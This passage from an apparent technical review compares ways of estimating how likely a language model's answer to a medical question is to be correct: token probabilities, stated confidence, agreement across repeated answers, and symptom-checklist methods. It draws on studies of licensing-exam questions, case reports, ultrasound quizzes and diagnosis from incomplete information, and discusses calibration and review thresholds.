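| D | 1.0 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| E | 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

B is the most probable answer at every temperature, but its probability ranges from 52% to 95% with the same scores. Adjusting the temperature is therefore a simple way to correct overconfidence. Guo and colleagues recommended choosing the value of *T* that best fits a set of examples with known answers, then using it for new ones.

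Chat services instead use temperature to control how random the output is. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 100%. Bentegeac and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and still obtained a range of letter probabilities, so the services they used must have calculated the reported values without applying that setting.

Researchers also have to find the answer token in each reply. In "The correct answer is: B.", for example, it is "B". Plaut and colleagues searched each reply for the first letter followed by a period, then for a letter alone or the text of an option. If the search failed, they marked the answer wrong and set its confidence to zero. This happened in 0.3% of nearly 600,000 replies, mostly from weaker models. Services usually return the logarithm of the probability, so a value of −0.105 corresponds to 90%.

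### Whether to renormalise over the options

The softmax formula covers the whole vocabulary, so some probability goes to tokens other than the five answer letters. The model might begin its answer with "The" or a lower-case "b". In the example, the exponentials for the five letters sum to about 193. If other tokens added 20 to that sum, B's probability at a temperature of 1 would fall from 77% to 70%.

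Researchers can leave the 70% as it is or renormalise, which means dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total for all the letters:

$$P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \{A,\dots,E\}} p_j}$$

Renormalising gives the probability of B if the model must choose one of the five letters. It removes differences that come only from formatting. The letters' probabilities sum to at most 1, so renormalising never lowers the confidence and makes an overconfident model look slightly more overconfident.

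*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* used renormalised values. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's service returned only the five most probable tokens, and when an option was not among them, the researchers set its probability to zero. Bentegeac and colleagues did not renormalise, because they wanted the simplest measure an ordinary user could obtain. The choice probably made little difference, because their template put "The correct answer is:" before the letter, and hardly anything except a letter is likely to follow.

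### Nine models on licensing exams

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) provided an early measurement of calibration on medical questions, using official USMLE practice material. On questions where the probability GPT-4 assigned to its chosen option averaged 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. That is close to its overall accuracy on these exams (49% to 59%, depending on the exam and the prompt), so even a very high probability was a poor indicator of whether its answer was right.

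Bentegeac and colleagues, at the University of Lille and its hospital, compared token probability with stated confidence on the same answers. They used three OpenAI models and six open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. One prompt asked for both the answer letter and a confidence number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. They report doing the main runs between May 29 and June 10, 2024, but the four Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models came out after that, so their runs must have been later. They ran additional tests in December 2024.

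The table gives their results on 2,522 USMLE-style questions from MedQA. The last three columns refer to a threshold on token probability.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Threshold | Right above it | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 94% | 57% |
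| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 100% | 85% | 47% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% | 45% |

Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all nine models, and every difference was statistically significant. The lowest AUROC for token probability, GPT-3.5 Turbo's, equals the highest for stated confidence. The abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability, but these discrepancies are much smaller than the gap between the two measures.

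The more accurate models generally had higher AUROCs. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that a model lacking the relevant knowledge spreads its probability over several letters, and that better models have learned representations that make this spread more informative. In their data, the probability was often spread out when the answer was wrong and almost entirely on one letter when it was right.

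Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,797 English questions from MedMCQA, 3,413 Chinese questions from the mainland exam, 2,808 questions from the Taiwanese exam and 1,079 French questions from FrMedMCQA. Token probability was the better predictor on these sets too. Small models did worse on the mainland Chinese questions, where AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B. Bentegeac and colleagues think these models saw too little Chinese text in training. But language may not be the whole explanation, because most mainland questions ask for a single fact, while most American ones describe a patient.

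Changing the prompt had little effect on how well token probability predicted correctness. Telling the model it was a medical expert or asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 made no significant difference. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised the AUROC of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.70 to 0.74 and that of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.73 to 0.76, but did not significantly change that of the other models. Results were similar for basic science and clinical questions.

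Two alternative ways of using the probabilities brought no improvement. The first was the Shannon entropy of the options' probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

which is low when one letter has nearly all the probability and high when several letters share it. If the top letter has 70%, entropy depends on whether the other 30% belongs to one rival or to three. That extra detail did not help, as GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.87 with either measure. The second alternative, perplexity, combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. It did worse for every model, with 0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70B. Most tokens in the reply belonged to the fixed template, and their probabilities carry little information about the medical question.

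### What a threshold does

For each model, Bentegeac and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises Youden's *J*, the share of right answers that fall above the threshold minus the share of wrong answers that do. For GPT-4o these shares were 79% and 13%. The model answered 89% of the questions correctly, so about 1,810 of its answers were above the threshold, about 36 of them wrong, and about 710 were below it, roughly 240 of them wrong.

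A physician who reviewed only the answers below the token-probability threshold would check 28% of all answers and see 87% of the errors. With the best threshold on stated confidence, the physician would check 38% and see 74% of the errors. For Llama 3.1-70B, a physician using the token-probability threshold would check just under half of the answers and see about 90% of the errors.

Youden's *J* gives equal weight to the share of errors missed and the share of correct answers reviewed unnecessarily. A hospital may consider missed errors worse and prefer a stricter threshold. Plaut and colleagues accounted for such preferences when they tested abstention on general questions. A right answer earned one point, declining to answer earned none, and a wrong answer lost one or two points. With the two-point penalty, declining to answer below a threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to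 27.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors to begin with, and its score rose from 60.0 to 65.2.

Bentegeac and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing their thresholds, so they appear to have chosen and scored each threshold on the same questions. This would make the accuracies in the table somewhat too high, though probably not by much, since there were about 2,500 questions and only one number to choose per model. AUROC is unaffected because it doesn't use a threshold. A greater risk is that a threshold chosen on one exam will fail on another exam, with another prompt or after an update to the model. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, chose their thresholds on 20 random questions and scored them on others. Using 20 questions worked almost as well as using half the data, but using ten worked much worse. A hospital could therefore set its own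 threshold with little labelled data, at least for questions similar to those it used.

Four of the published thresholds are 100%, which must be a rounded figure. For GPT-4o, differences such as 99.6% versus 99.99% separate safer answers from riskier ones. A screen that showed whole percentages would hide these differences.

### Better ranking, poor percentages

These thresholds also show how overconfident the raw probabilities were. All of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers above its threshold had a token probability of about 98% or more, yet only 73% of them were right, a gap of about 25 percentage points. Gemma 2-9B's answers above its threshold had a probability of nearly 100%, and 78% of them were right. The gap was only about two points for GPT-4o and three for Llama 3.1-70B, but these figures cover only the answers each model was surest of and don't measure calibration below the threshold.

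Bentegeac and colleagues measured calibration over all answers with the adaptive calibration error. All nine models tended to be overconfident. The error was below 0.10 for GPT-4o, above 0.30 for GPT-3.5 and above 0.40 for Phi-3-Mini. It was almost always lower for token probability than for stated confidence, but some of the larger models had a lower error with stated confidence. This may happen when token probabilities are near 100%, as with GPT-4o. Its stated confidence was mostly in the 90s, which is closer to its accuracy of 89%, even though its token probabilities ranked the answers better.

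The Brier score favoured token probability for every model. Bentegeac and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but part of the advantage must come from better discrimination. With token probability, GPT-4o scored 0.09, slightly better than the 0.098 it would have scored by always stating its accuracy of 89%. Gemma 2-9B scored 0.35. It was right about 60% of the time, so always stating 60% would have scored 0.24, and always stating 100% about 0.40. Taken at face value, its token probabilities were much worse than a constant 60%, although they ranked its answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74.

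Plaut and colleagues found the same split on general questions. They tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions with two prompts. Across the models, the AUROC of token probability correlated strongly with accuracy (0.83), while calibration error had no clear relationship with accuracy (−0.21). They conclude that discrimination, but not calibration, should keep improving as models become more capable. The evidence for the calibration claim is weaker, because with only 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with values from about −0.67 to 0.36. More accurate models could still be moderately better calibrated.

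Preference training may cause some of the overconfidence. Whatever the cause, raw token probabilities need to be recalibrated on questions with known answers before they can be used to estimate the chance that an answer is correct.

### Models that return no probabilities

Users can get token probabilities only if the provider returns them or if they run the model themselves. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither service returned them in 2024. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* obtained no usable values from DeepSeek's service or from OpenAI's o3. Someone who wants these probabilities may therefore have to use an open model, or an older commercial one, that answers fewer questions correctly. The loss in discrimination can be small, since Llama 3.1-70B's AUROC was only 0.03 below GPT-4o's.

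Token probability is harder to use for free-text diagnoses, which have no single answer letter. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a wrong diagnosis that received a high average token probability because only its first token was uncertain.

### After the model has reasoned

Bentegeac and colleagues had the models give the letter immediately. Newer models usually write out their reasoning first, and this changes what the letter's probability measures. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", then "C" is almost certain to follow, whether the reasoning was sound or not. The probability of the letter now depends on the question *q* and on one particular chain of reasoning *r*. To get the probability that the model would answer C to this question, one would have to average over all the chains it might have written:

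$$P(\text{C} \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(\text{C} \mid q, r)$$

Suppose a model gives its final letter a probability of 99% in every attempt, but its reasoning leads to C in six out of ten attempts and to B in the other four. The 99% does not reflect this variation, because it is the probability of the letter given the reasoning already written. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether that particular answer is right.

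Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU, a collection of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for the answer letter alone, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy, but it also raised the average probability of the chosen letter for every model, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

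The table shows the expected calibration error for both prompts. The last two columns include only the questions on which a model chose the same letter both times.

| Model | All questions, letter only | All questions, reasoning first | Same answer, letter only | Same answer, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
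| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all questions, calibration became worse for five models and slightly better for the two from OpenAI. The last two columns are more informative because a model that gives the same answers has the same accuracy, so any change in calibration error comes from its confidence. In those columns, the error rose for all seven models, though by only 0.02 for GPT-4o. On the full set, GPT-4o's higher accuracy after reasoning apparently more than made up for the inflated probabilities.

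MMLU includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, and the probability of the chosen letter rose with reasoning in almost every subject for nearly all models. In a medical example from Fu and colleagues, the model had to choose which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. Its reasoning wrongly counted a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but it still chose slow heartbeat, the correct answer. The letter's probability was about ten percentage points higher than without the reasoning, although the reasoning contradicted the answer. In another example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, while correct reasoning typically produced more than 99%. The probability after reasoning can therefore still contain some information about whether the answer is correct, but only within a narrow range near 100%.

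*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence usually had a slightly lower calibration error than token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, which seems to contradict Bentegeac and colleagues. The reasoning may also explain this result, because the models had to write a short justification before the answer. The researchers concluded that this biases the letter's probability, and they moved the comparison to an appendix.

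Stated confidence does not necessarily suffer in the same way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than comparable models without long reasoning. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more confident on questions they got wrong however long they reasoned. Although neither result concerns the probability of the answer letter, together with Fu and colleagues' measurements they suggest that the advantage token probability had in 2024 may not carry over to models that reason first.

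### How the comparison is set up

Even without any reasoning, the text before an answer affects the answer's token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this can change a comparison between token probability and stated confidence. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of general questions, for 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the mark for correctness fixed, and measured the token probability of that answer after different prompts.

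In one version the answer followed the question alone, and in another it followed the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The models answered in their own words, so the token probability here is averaged over the answer's tokens.

| | Stated confidence | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
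| Average ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability after the bare question but a lower one after the original prompt, although the answers are identical. The confidence intervals support a change in which signal is better in eight of the 20 combinations.

Average calibration error was about the same after the bare question and the original prompt, even though the token probabilities were very different. The mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, which made the models underconfident in most combinations, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which made them overconfident in all 20. In eight combinations, the change of prompt also clearly changed which signal was better calibrated.

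Most of the effect came from the instruction to give only a short answer. Given only the question, a chat model is likely to begin with a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability even if the model reliably answers the question correctly. Asking for a confidence number changed the level of the probabilities but had almost no effect on the ranking.

Multiple-choice questions are less sensitive to the prompt. When Kim and Kang showed the options for two of their question sets and asked for a letter, changing the prompt never changed which confidence measure had the higher AUROC. The effect on calibration error was small for four of the five models but large for Qwen3.5-9B. None of the questions came from medical exams, but the format resembles MedQA, so the ranking advantage that Bentegeac and colleagues found is unlikely to be an artefact of their prompt. Bentegeac and colleagues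 also took each probability from the prompt that had produced the answer, as Kim and Kang recommend for a system that checks its own answers. Calibration figures and thresholds transfer less well between prompts. In Kim and Kang's free-text tests, a correction fitted with one prompt did not work with another, so a hospital that changes its prompt would have to set its threshold again.

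## Diagnostic cases and agreement among repeated answers

When a doctor asks a model for a diagnosis, the model replies in words instead of an answer letter. Most diseases have several names, most of which are several tokens long. If a model writes "heart attack" in 45% of its replies to a case and "myocardial infarction" in 40%, it names the same disease 85% of the time, but neither phrase has a probability above 45%.

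Researchers can combine the probabilities of all the tokens in the phrase, but each method has a drawback. Averaging can hide a single low-probability token, as happened with the wrong diagnosis in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. Taking the lowest probability in the phrase would expose that token, but it would also give a low score to a diagnosis of heart attack, because the model splits its probability between "heart" and "myocardial" even when it gives the disease itself a high probability.

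Sample agreement avoids token probabilities altogether. Researchers put the same question to the model *K* times, group the answers that name the same disease, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. If group *g* holds $n_g$ answers,

$$c = \max_g \frac{n_g}{K}$$

The method works with any chatbot, including those that return no probabilities. It also suits models that reason before they answer, because each run contains its own chain of reasoning.

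### An example with 15 answers

Suppose a model gives these 15 answers to a case of sudden chest pain and breathlessness.

| Wording | Answers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| pulmonary embolism | 6 | pulmonary embolism |
| acute pulmonary embolus | 3 | pulmonary embolism |
| community-acquired pneumonia | 3 | pneumonia |
| pneumonia | 1 | pneumonia |
| pericarditis | 2 | pericarditis |

The largest group has nine answers, so the model's diagnosis is pulmonary embolism and its confidence is 9/15, or 60%. If a program counted only identical wordings, the confidence would be 6/15, or 40%. The confidence therefore depends on the grouping as well as on the model. A physician can judge which wordings mean the same thing for a few cases, but larger studies use a second model.

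Agreement doesn't measure how the remaining answers are spread. If the other six answers had named six different diseases, agreement would still be 60%, but semantic entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the groups, would rise from 1.34 to 2.00 bits. Semantic entropy did well on clinical questions in *Different Questions, Different Models* (2025), but like agreement, it needs several answers to each question.

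Fifteen answers give only a rough estimate. If a model would name pulmonary embolism in 60% of a very large number of runs, the share in 15 runs would typically be off by about 13 percentage points. With 41 runs, the typical error is about eight points. The answers must also be able to vary, because at a temperature near 0 a model gives almost the same reply every time, and agreement is close to 100% whether or not the reply is correct.

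### Withholding answers on MedQA

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google ran an early medical test of the idea in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023). They tested Flan-PaLM, the general model from which they had built the paper's medical model, Med-PaLM. Flan-PaLM answered each MedQA question 41 times with written reasoning. The researchers counted how many of the 41 runs gave the same option and withheld the answer when the count was too low. When they withheld 45% of the answers, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

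Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of all the four-option questions correctly when it took the most common answer from 11 runs. If its accuracy with 41 runs was similar, it would have answered about half of the withheld questions correctly, and those questions would have contained about 70% of its errors. Low agreement was thus a useful warning, but a doctor would have had to answer nearly half of the exam. Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary. They measured how accuracy changed as the required agreement rose, which tests discrimination, and did not report calibration.

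### Three confidence signals on open-ended cases

In the spring of 2024, a team of researchers compared sample agreement with stated confidence and token probability on cases without answer options. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B on three sets of questions:

- 418 MedQA questions from the two later steps of the USMLE, which test clinical reasoning, with the options removed. Of these, 179 asked for a diagnosis and 239 for a treatment or next step.
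- The 200 most recent case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) as of January 25, 2024, with the published expert's diagnosis as the right answer.
- 105 new scenarios based on difficult cases from Stanford's internal medicine wards, 54 on diagnosis and 51 on treatment.

Two physicians graded each answer without seeing each other's grades, and a third decided when they disagreed. An answer counted as right if it was as correct and specific as the reference answer. The two graders agreed 93% of the time (kappa of 0.85, which corrects for chance agreement), so grading errors probably had little effect on the results.

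For stated confidence, the team showed the model its own answer and asked for a score from 0 to 100, in a second prompt with the wording that Boie and colleagues later used. For token probability, they took the average and the minimum over the tokens of the answer. For sample agreement, they ran each question 15 times and measured agreement in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 picked out the most common answer and counted how many of the 15 matched it. In the second, a smaller model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them,

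$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

and the similarity across all 15 answers served as the confidence. The answer closest to the average embedding counted as the model's diagnosis.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the three sets and the highest AUROC that any version of sample agreement reached.

| Model | MedQA | Stanford | NEJM | AUROC, diagnosis | AUROC, treatment |
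|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 62% | 32% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 51% | 23% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3-70B | 48% | 55% | 26% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2-70B | 22% | 21% | 14% | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Agreement had the highest AUROC in six of the eight combinations of model and task. Stated confidence did better for diagnosis with Llama 3, and token probability did better for treatment with Llama 2. The AUROCs in the table are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of several versions that differed in temperature and in how they measured agreement. AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.79 for embedding similarity and from 0.66 to 0.74 for GPT-4's counts. Those for stated confidence and token probability were often below 0.70.

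Token probability did better than stated confidence for the two older models and worse for GPT-4 and Llama 3. Bentegeac and colleagues, by contrast, found that token probability did better for all nine of their models. Their models answered immediately with a letter, whereas almost all the prompts here asked for a rationale first and the answers were phrases. Both differences make token probability harder to interpret here, so the two results are compatible.

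#### Diagnosis and treatment

Nearly all the signals separated right from wrong answers better on diagnosis questions than on treatment questions. The researchers suggest that training text may contain more about diagnosis, or that treatment questions often have several partly correct answers and only one best one. The second explanation is plausible particularly for agreement among repeated answers, because a model that knows three drugs are acceptable may alternate among them. Its low agreement then has little to do with whether it understands the case.

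The gap of 0.08 between GPT-4's results for diagnosis and treatment could also come from the mix of questions. All 200 journal cases asked for a diagnosis, and they were much harder than the other questions. If the AUROC covers the three sets together, a signal can raise its AUROC on diagnosis just by being lower on the journal cases. A score that only distinguished journal cases from the others would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on diagnosis, by a rough calculation from GPT-4's accuracies, without any information about individual answers. The treatment questions offered no such advantage. Comparing the two tasks within MedQA alone would be fairer.

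#### Why embedding similarity was badly calibrated

The researchers measured calibration on diagnosis questions, for signals with an AUROC of at least 0.70 only. GPT-4's counts came closest to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and GPT-3.5's token probabilities were about as well calibrated. GPT-4's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its counts, and stated confidence was too high for nearly every model and setting. Embedding similarity had the poorest calibration, even though it had the best discrimination.

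The reason is that cosine similarity measures how closely the embeddings of two answers align, not the proportion of answers that agree. Two answers that name different diseases are both short medical phrases, often about the same organ, so their embeddings point in similar directions. "Viral meningitis" and "bacterial meningitis" would count as different answers in a tally but would have a high similarity. Almost all the similarity scores in this study lay between 0.8 and 1.0. GPT-4 diagnosed roughly half of the cases correctly, so if no score fell below 0.8, the ECE would be at least 0.3.

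The order of the scores within that narrow range was still informative. Similarity is also finer-grained than a count out of 15, which can take at most 15 values, and it can give partial credit to answers that nearly match. The researchers therefore recommend embeddings for users who have marked cases they can use to recalibrate the scores, and GPT-4's counts for users who do not.

### Twenty answers to each ultrasound case

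*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, by four researchers at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, tested newer models on cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine's online quizzes. Of 330 quizzes, the researchers kept the 94 with answer options, which avoided the need to group free-text diagnoses. Each case had one to five images, always including ultrasound, and a line of text giving the patient's age, sex and complaint or history. The society's members, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

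GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o each answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and stated a confidence each time. The first three ran with their reasoning modes on. The researchers computed the share of runs that chose the most common option. They also computed a "Top Weighted Score" by multiplying each option's share of runs by the average stated confidence in those runs and taking the highest result. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, option A scores 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. In the table, "stated" is the confidence from the first run and accuracy is that of the most common answer.

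| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 72% | 68% | 47% |
| AUROC, stated | 0.706 | 0.532 | 0.719 | 0.597 |
| AUROC, agreement | 0.668 | 0.790 | 0.740 | 0.577 |
| AUROC, weighted score | 0.676 | 0.826 | 0.767 | 0.629 |
| ECE, stated | 0.340 | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.468 |
| ECE, agreement | 0.304 | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| ECE, weighted score | 0.192 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.356 |

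Gemini 3 Pro was the only model for which agreement was clearly better than stated confidence at separating right from wrong answers. The confidence intervals overlapped widely for the other three models, and stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC for Claude and GPT-4o. The advantage of agreement in the 2024 comparison therefore does not extend to every newer model, at least on multiple-choice image questions.

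All four models were also far more consistent than accurate. If they were overconfident in every band, their average agreement equals accuracy plus ECE, which is between 86% and 89% for each model. GPT-4o repeated itself about as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, but its accuracy was 26 percentage points lower, so 89% agreement cannot imply the same chance of being correct for both. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a model with a fixed misconception repeats the same wrong answer.

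*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by the agreement and entropy across repeated answers to clinical problems that were hard for the models. OpenAI's o1, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate, but all four were overconfident. Smaller models were less accurate and even more overconfident.

#### The weighted score

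The weighted score had the lowest ECE for three models and almost the lowest for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the scores were overconfident and multiplying them by a stated confidence below 100% lowers them, as the typicality formula of Qin and colleagues also did. But AUROC also rose by 0.01 to 0.05 over plain agreement for all four models, so the stated percentages seem to have added a little information. The researchers devised the score after collecting the data and say it needs testing on other cases.

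With the weighted score, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.163 and GPT-5 had 0.185, better than the 0.20 and 0.22 or so they would have had if their confidence had always equaled their overall accuracy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.259) and GPT-4o (0.368) did worse than that constant confidence, which would have scored about 0.25 for each.

The researchers also tried a normalised entropy score that equals 1 when all 20 answers match and 0 when they are spread evenly over the five options. Its ECE was lower than plain agreement's for every model, and they conclude that the spread of answers gives better-calibrated confidence than the leading answer alone. But the AUROC of the two measures differed by no more than 0.015. The entropy score is usually lower than the agreement score. For example, 18 answers for one option and two for another give an agreement of 0.90 and an entropy score of 0.80. The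 better ECE may therefore be another effect of lowering confidence scores that were too high.

#### The cost of repetition

Collecting repeated answers is slower and more expensive. One GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens on average, while twenty took 29 minutes and almost 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o took 6 seconds for one answer and about two minutes for twenty. Running the model in parallel would shorten the wait but would not reduce the expense. The researchers judged that about ten runs per case were enough for stable results. Taking the most common of ten answers raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy to 55%, from 49% on its first answer, but did not significantly change the accuracy of the other three models.

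### When part of the evidence is missing

Exam questions and case reports give the reader everything needed for a diagnosis, but at the start of a consultation a doctor may know only that the patient has a fever. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* tested 27 ways of measuring confidence when information is incomplete. Its cases were 171 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus collection, 231 doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD, and 181 MedQA questions without options. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 were given 1% of each case (a single exchange or sentence), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and had to name a diagnosis at each stage.

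Accuracy rose roughly linearly as the models saw more of the case. The researchers averaged confidence and accuracy at each of the six stages and calculated the correlation between the two averages. The table compares the simplest version of sample agreement with plain stated confidence.

| Model and cases | Correlation, agreement | Correlation, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.56 | 0.87 |
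| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Stated confidence rose with accuracy in all six combinations, while agreement did so reliably only on MedQA. But a high correlation does not show that a model is well calibrated. If accuracy rises from 10% to 60% and stated confidence rises linearly with it from 90% to 95%, the correlation is 1, yet the model is badly overconfident throughout. The benchmark does not report ECE. Each correlation is based on only six points, so only large differences between correlations are meaningful.

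The AUROC results show the same pattern less clearly. On DDXPlus and MediTOD, the best form of stated confidence scored between 0.63 and 0.68, and the best of the 13 agreement measures scored between 0.59 and 0.65. On MedQA, agreement scored higher, at 0.67 to 0.69, compared with 0.64 for stated confidence. The entropy of Llama 3.1's token probabilities did better than either on MedQA, at 0.77, but was at chance on DDXPlus.

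#### Why agreement fails on vague symptoms

A model's repeated answers can agree even when the diagnosis is uncertain. One proposed explanation is that common diseases dominate what the model has learned. Given only a fever, it answers "flu" again and again, although a cold or pneumonia is also possible.

The problem would remain even if the model's estimates of disease frequencies were perfect. Suppose that among patients with a certain set of symptoms, 40% have flu, 35% a cold and 25% pneumonia. A model asked for the most likely disease should answer "flu" every time, so its agreement would be 100% and its accuracy 40%. Agreement would be calibrated only if the model's answers varied at random in proportion to the frequency of each disease, which would make them less accurate. Stated confidence can be calibrated without this loss of accuracy, because the model can answer "flu" in every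 run and give its confidence as 40%.

#### A checklist of symptoms

The benchmark's researchers also propose a method called MedConf. After the model makes a diagnosis, the system searches medical texts for passages about that disease, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a level of importance. The model then marks each symptom as supported by the patient's account, missing from it or contradicted by it, and gives a confidence score based on the result. In one example, the model suspects appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever fits, but other decisive symptoms are missing, so the model gives a confidence score of 30.

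MedConf's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, higher than the best existing method's in all six combinations. The paper gives two values for Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus, 0.722 in the main comparison and 0.772 in the test of the method's components, so MedConf's lead over plain stated confidence (0.670) there is either 0.05 or 0.10. Without the search of medical texts, MedConf's AUROC was also 0.670, so the benefit seems to depend on giving the model something to check its diagnosis against.

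The researchers then used each confidence measure to decide when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions. With average token probability, the system stopped after about five utterances and diagnosed 24% of the virtual patients correctly. With sample agreement, it stopped after 18 utterances and diagnosed 30% correctly. Stated confidence and MedConf both reached 36%, stated confidence after 25 utterances and MedConf after 18. These results depend on the cut-off as well as the measure, since a stricter cut-off would have led to more questions with any of the measures.

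Stated confidence was more sensitive to repeated information than agreement or MedConf. When the researchers added a reworded copy of one or two earlier exchanges, which contained no new information, Llama 3.1's stated confidence in individual cases varied by about 48% of its average, compared with 24% for agreement and 12% for MedConf.

### Varying the evidence in a single diagnosis

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested more directly whether stated confidence follows the evidence. Nazzal wrote a bank of clinical features for two conditions that doctors can confuse in older patients, Alzheimer-type cognitive decline and cognitive impairment caused by depression. Gradual decline over years and poor delayed recall favour the first, while low mood and variable effort favour the second. He used these features to generate 45 vignettes,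 with evidence ranging from strong support for one condition, through an even balance, to strong support for the other. At each level, some vignettes were clear, some contained conflicting features and some lacked an important item such as cognitive test results.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answered each vignette with three different prompts, choosing one of the two conditions and giving a confidence from 0 to 100. On the 108 trials that had a right answer, it was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident by 15 points overall. Its AUROC was 0.88. Confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about five points when information was missing. After adjustment for the strength of the evidence, confidence was still about five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

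Conflicting evidence had almost no effect on the model's confidence. In vignettes with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline and some signs of depression, the model was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Although the model was underconfident overall, it was overconfident by 28 points in these cases, which a doctor would find hardest.

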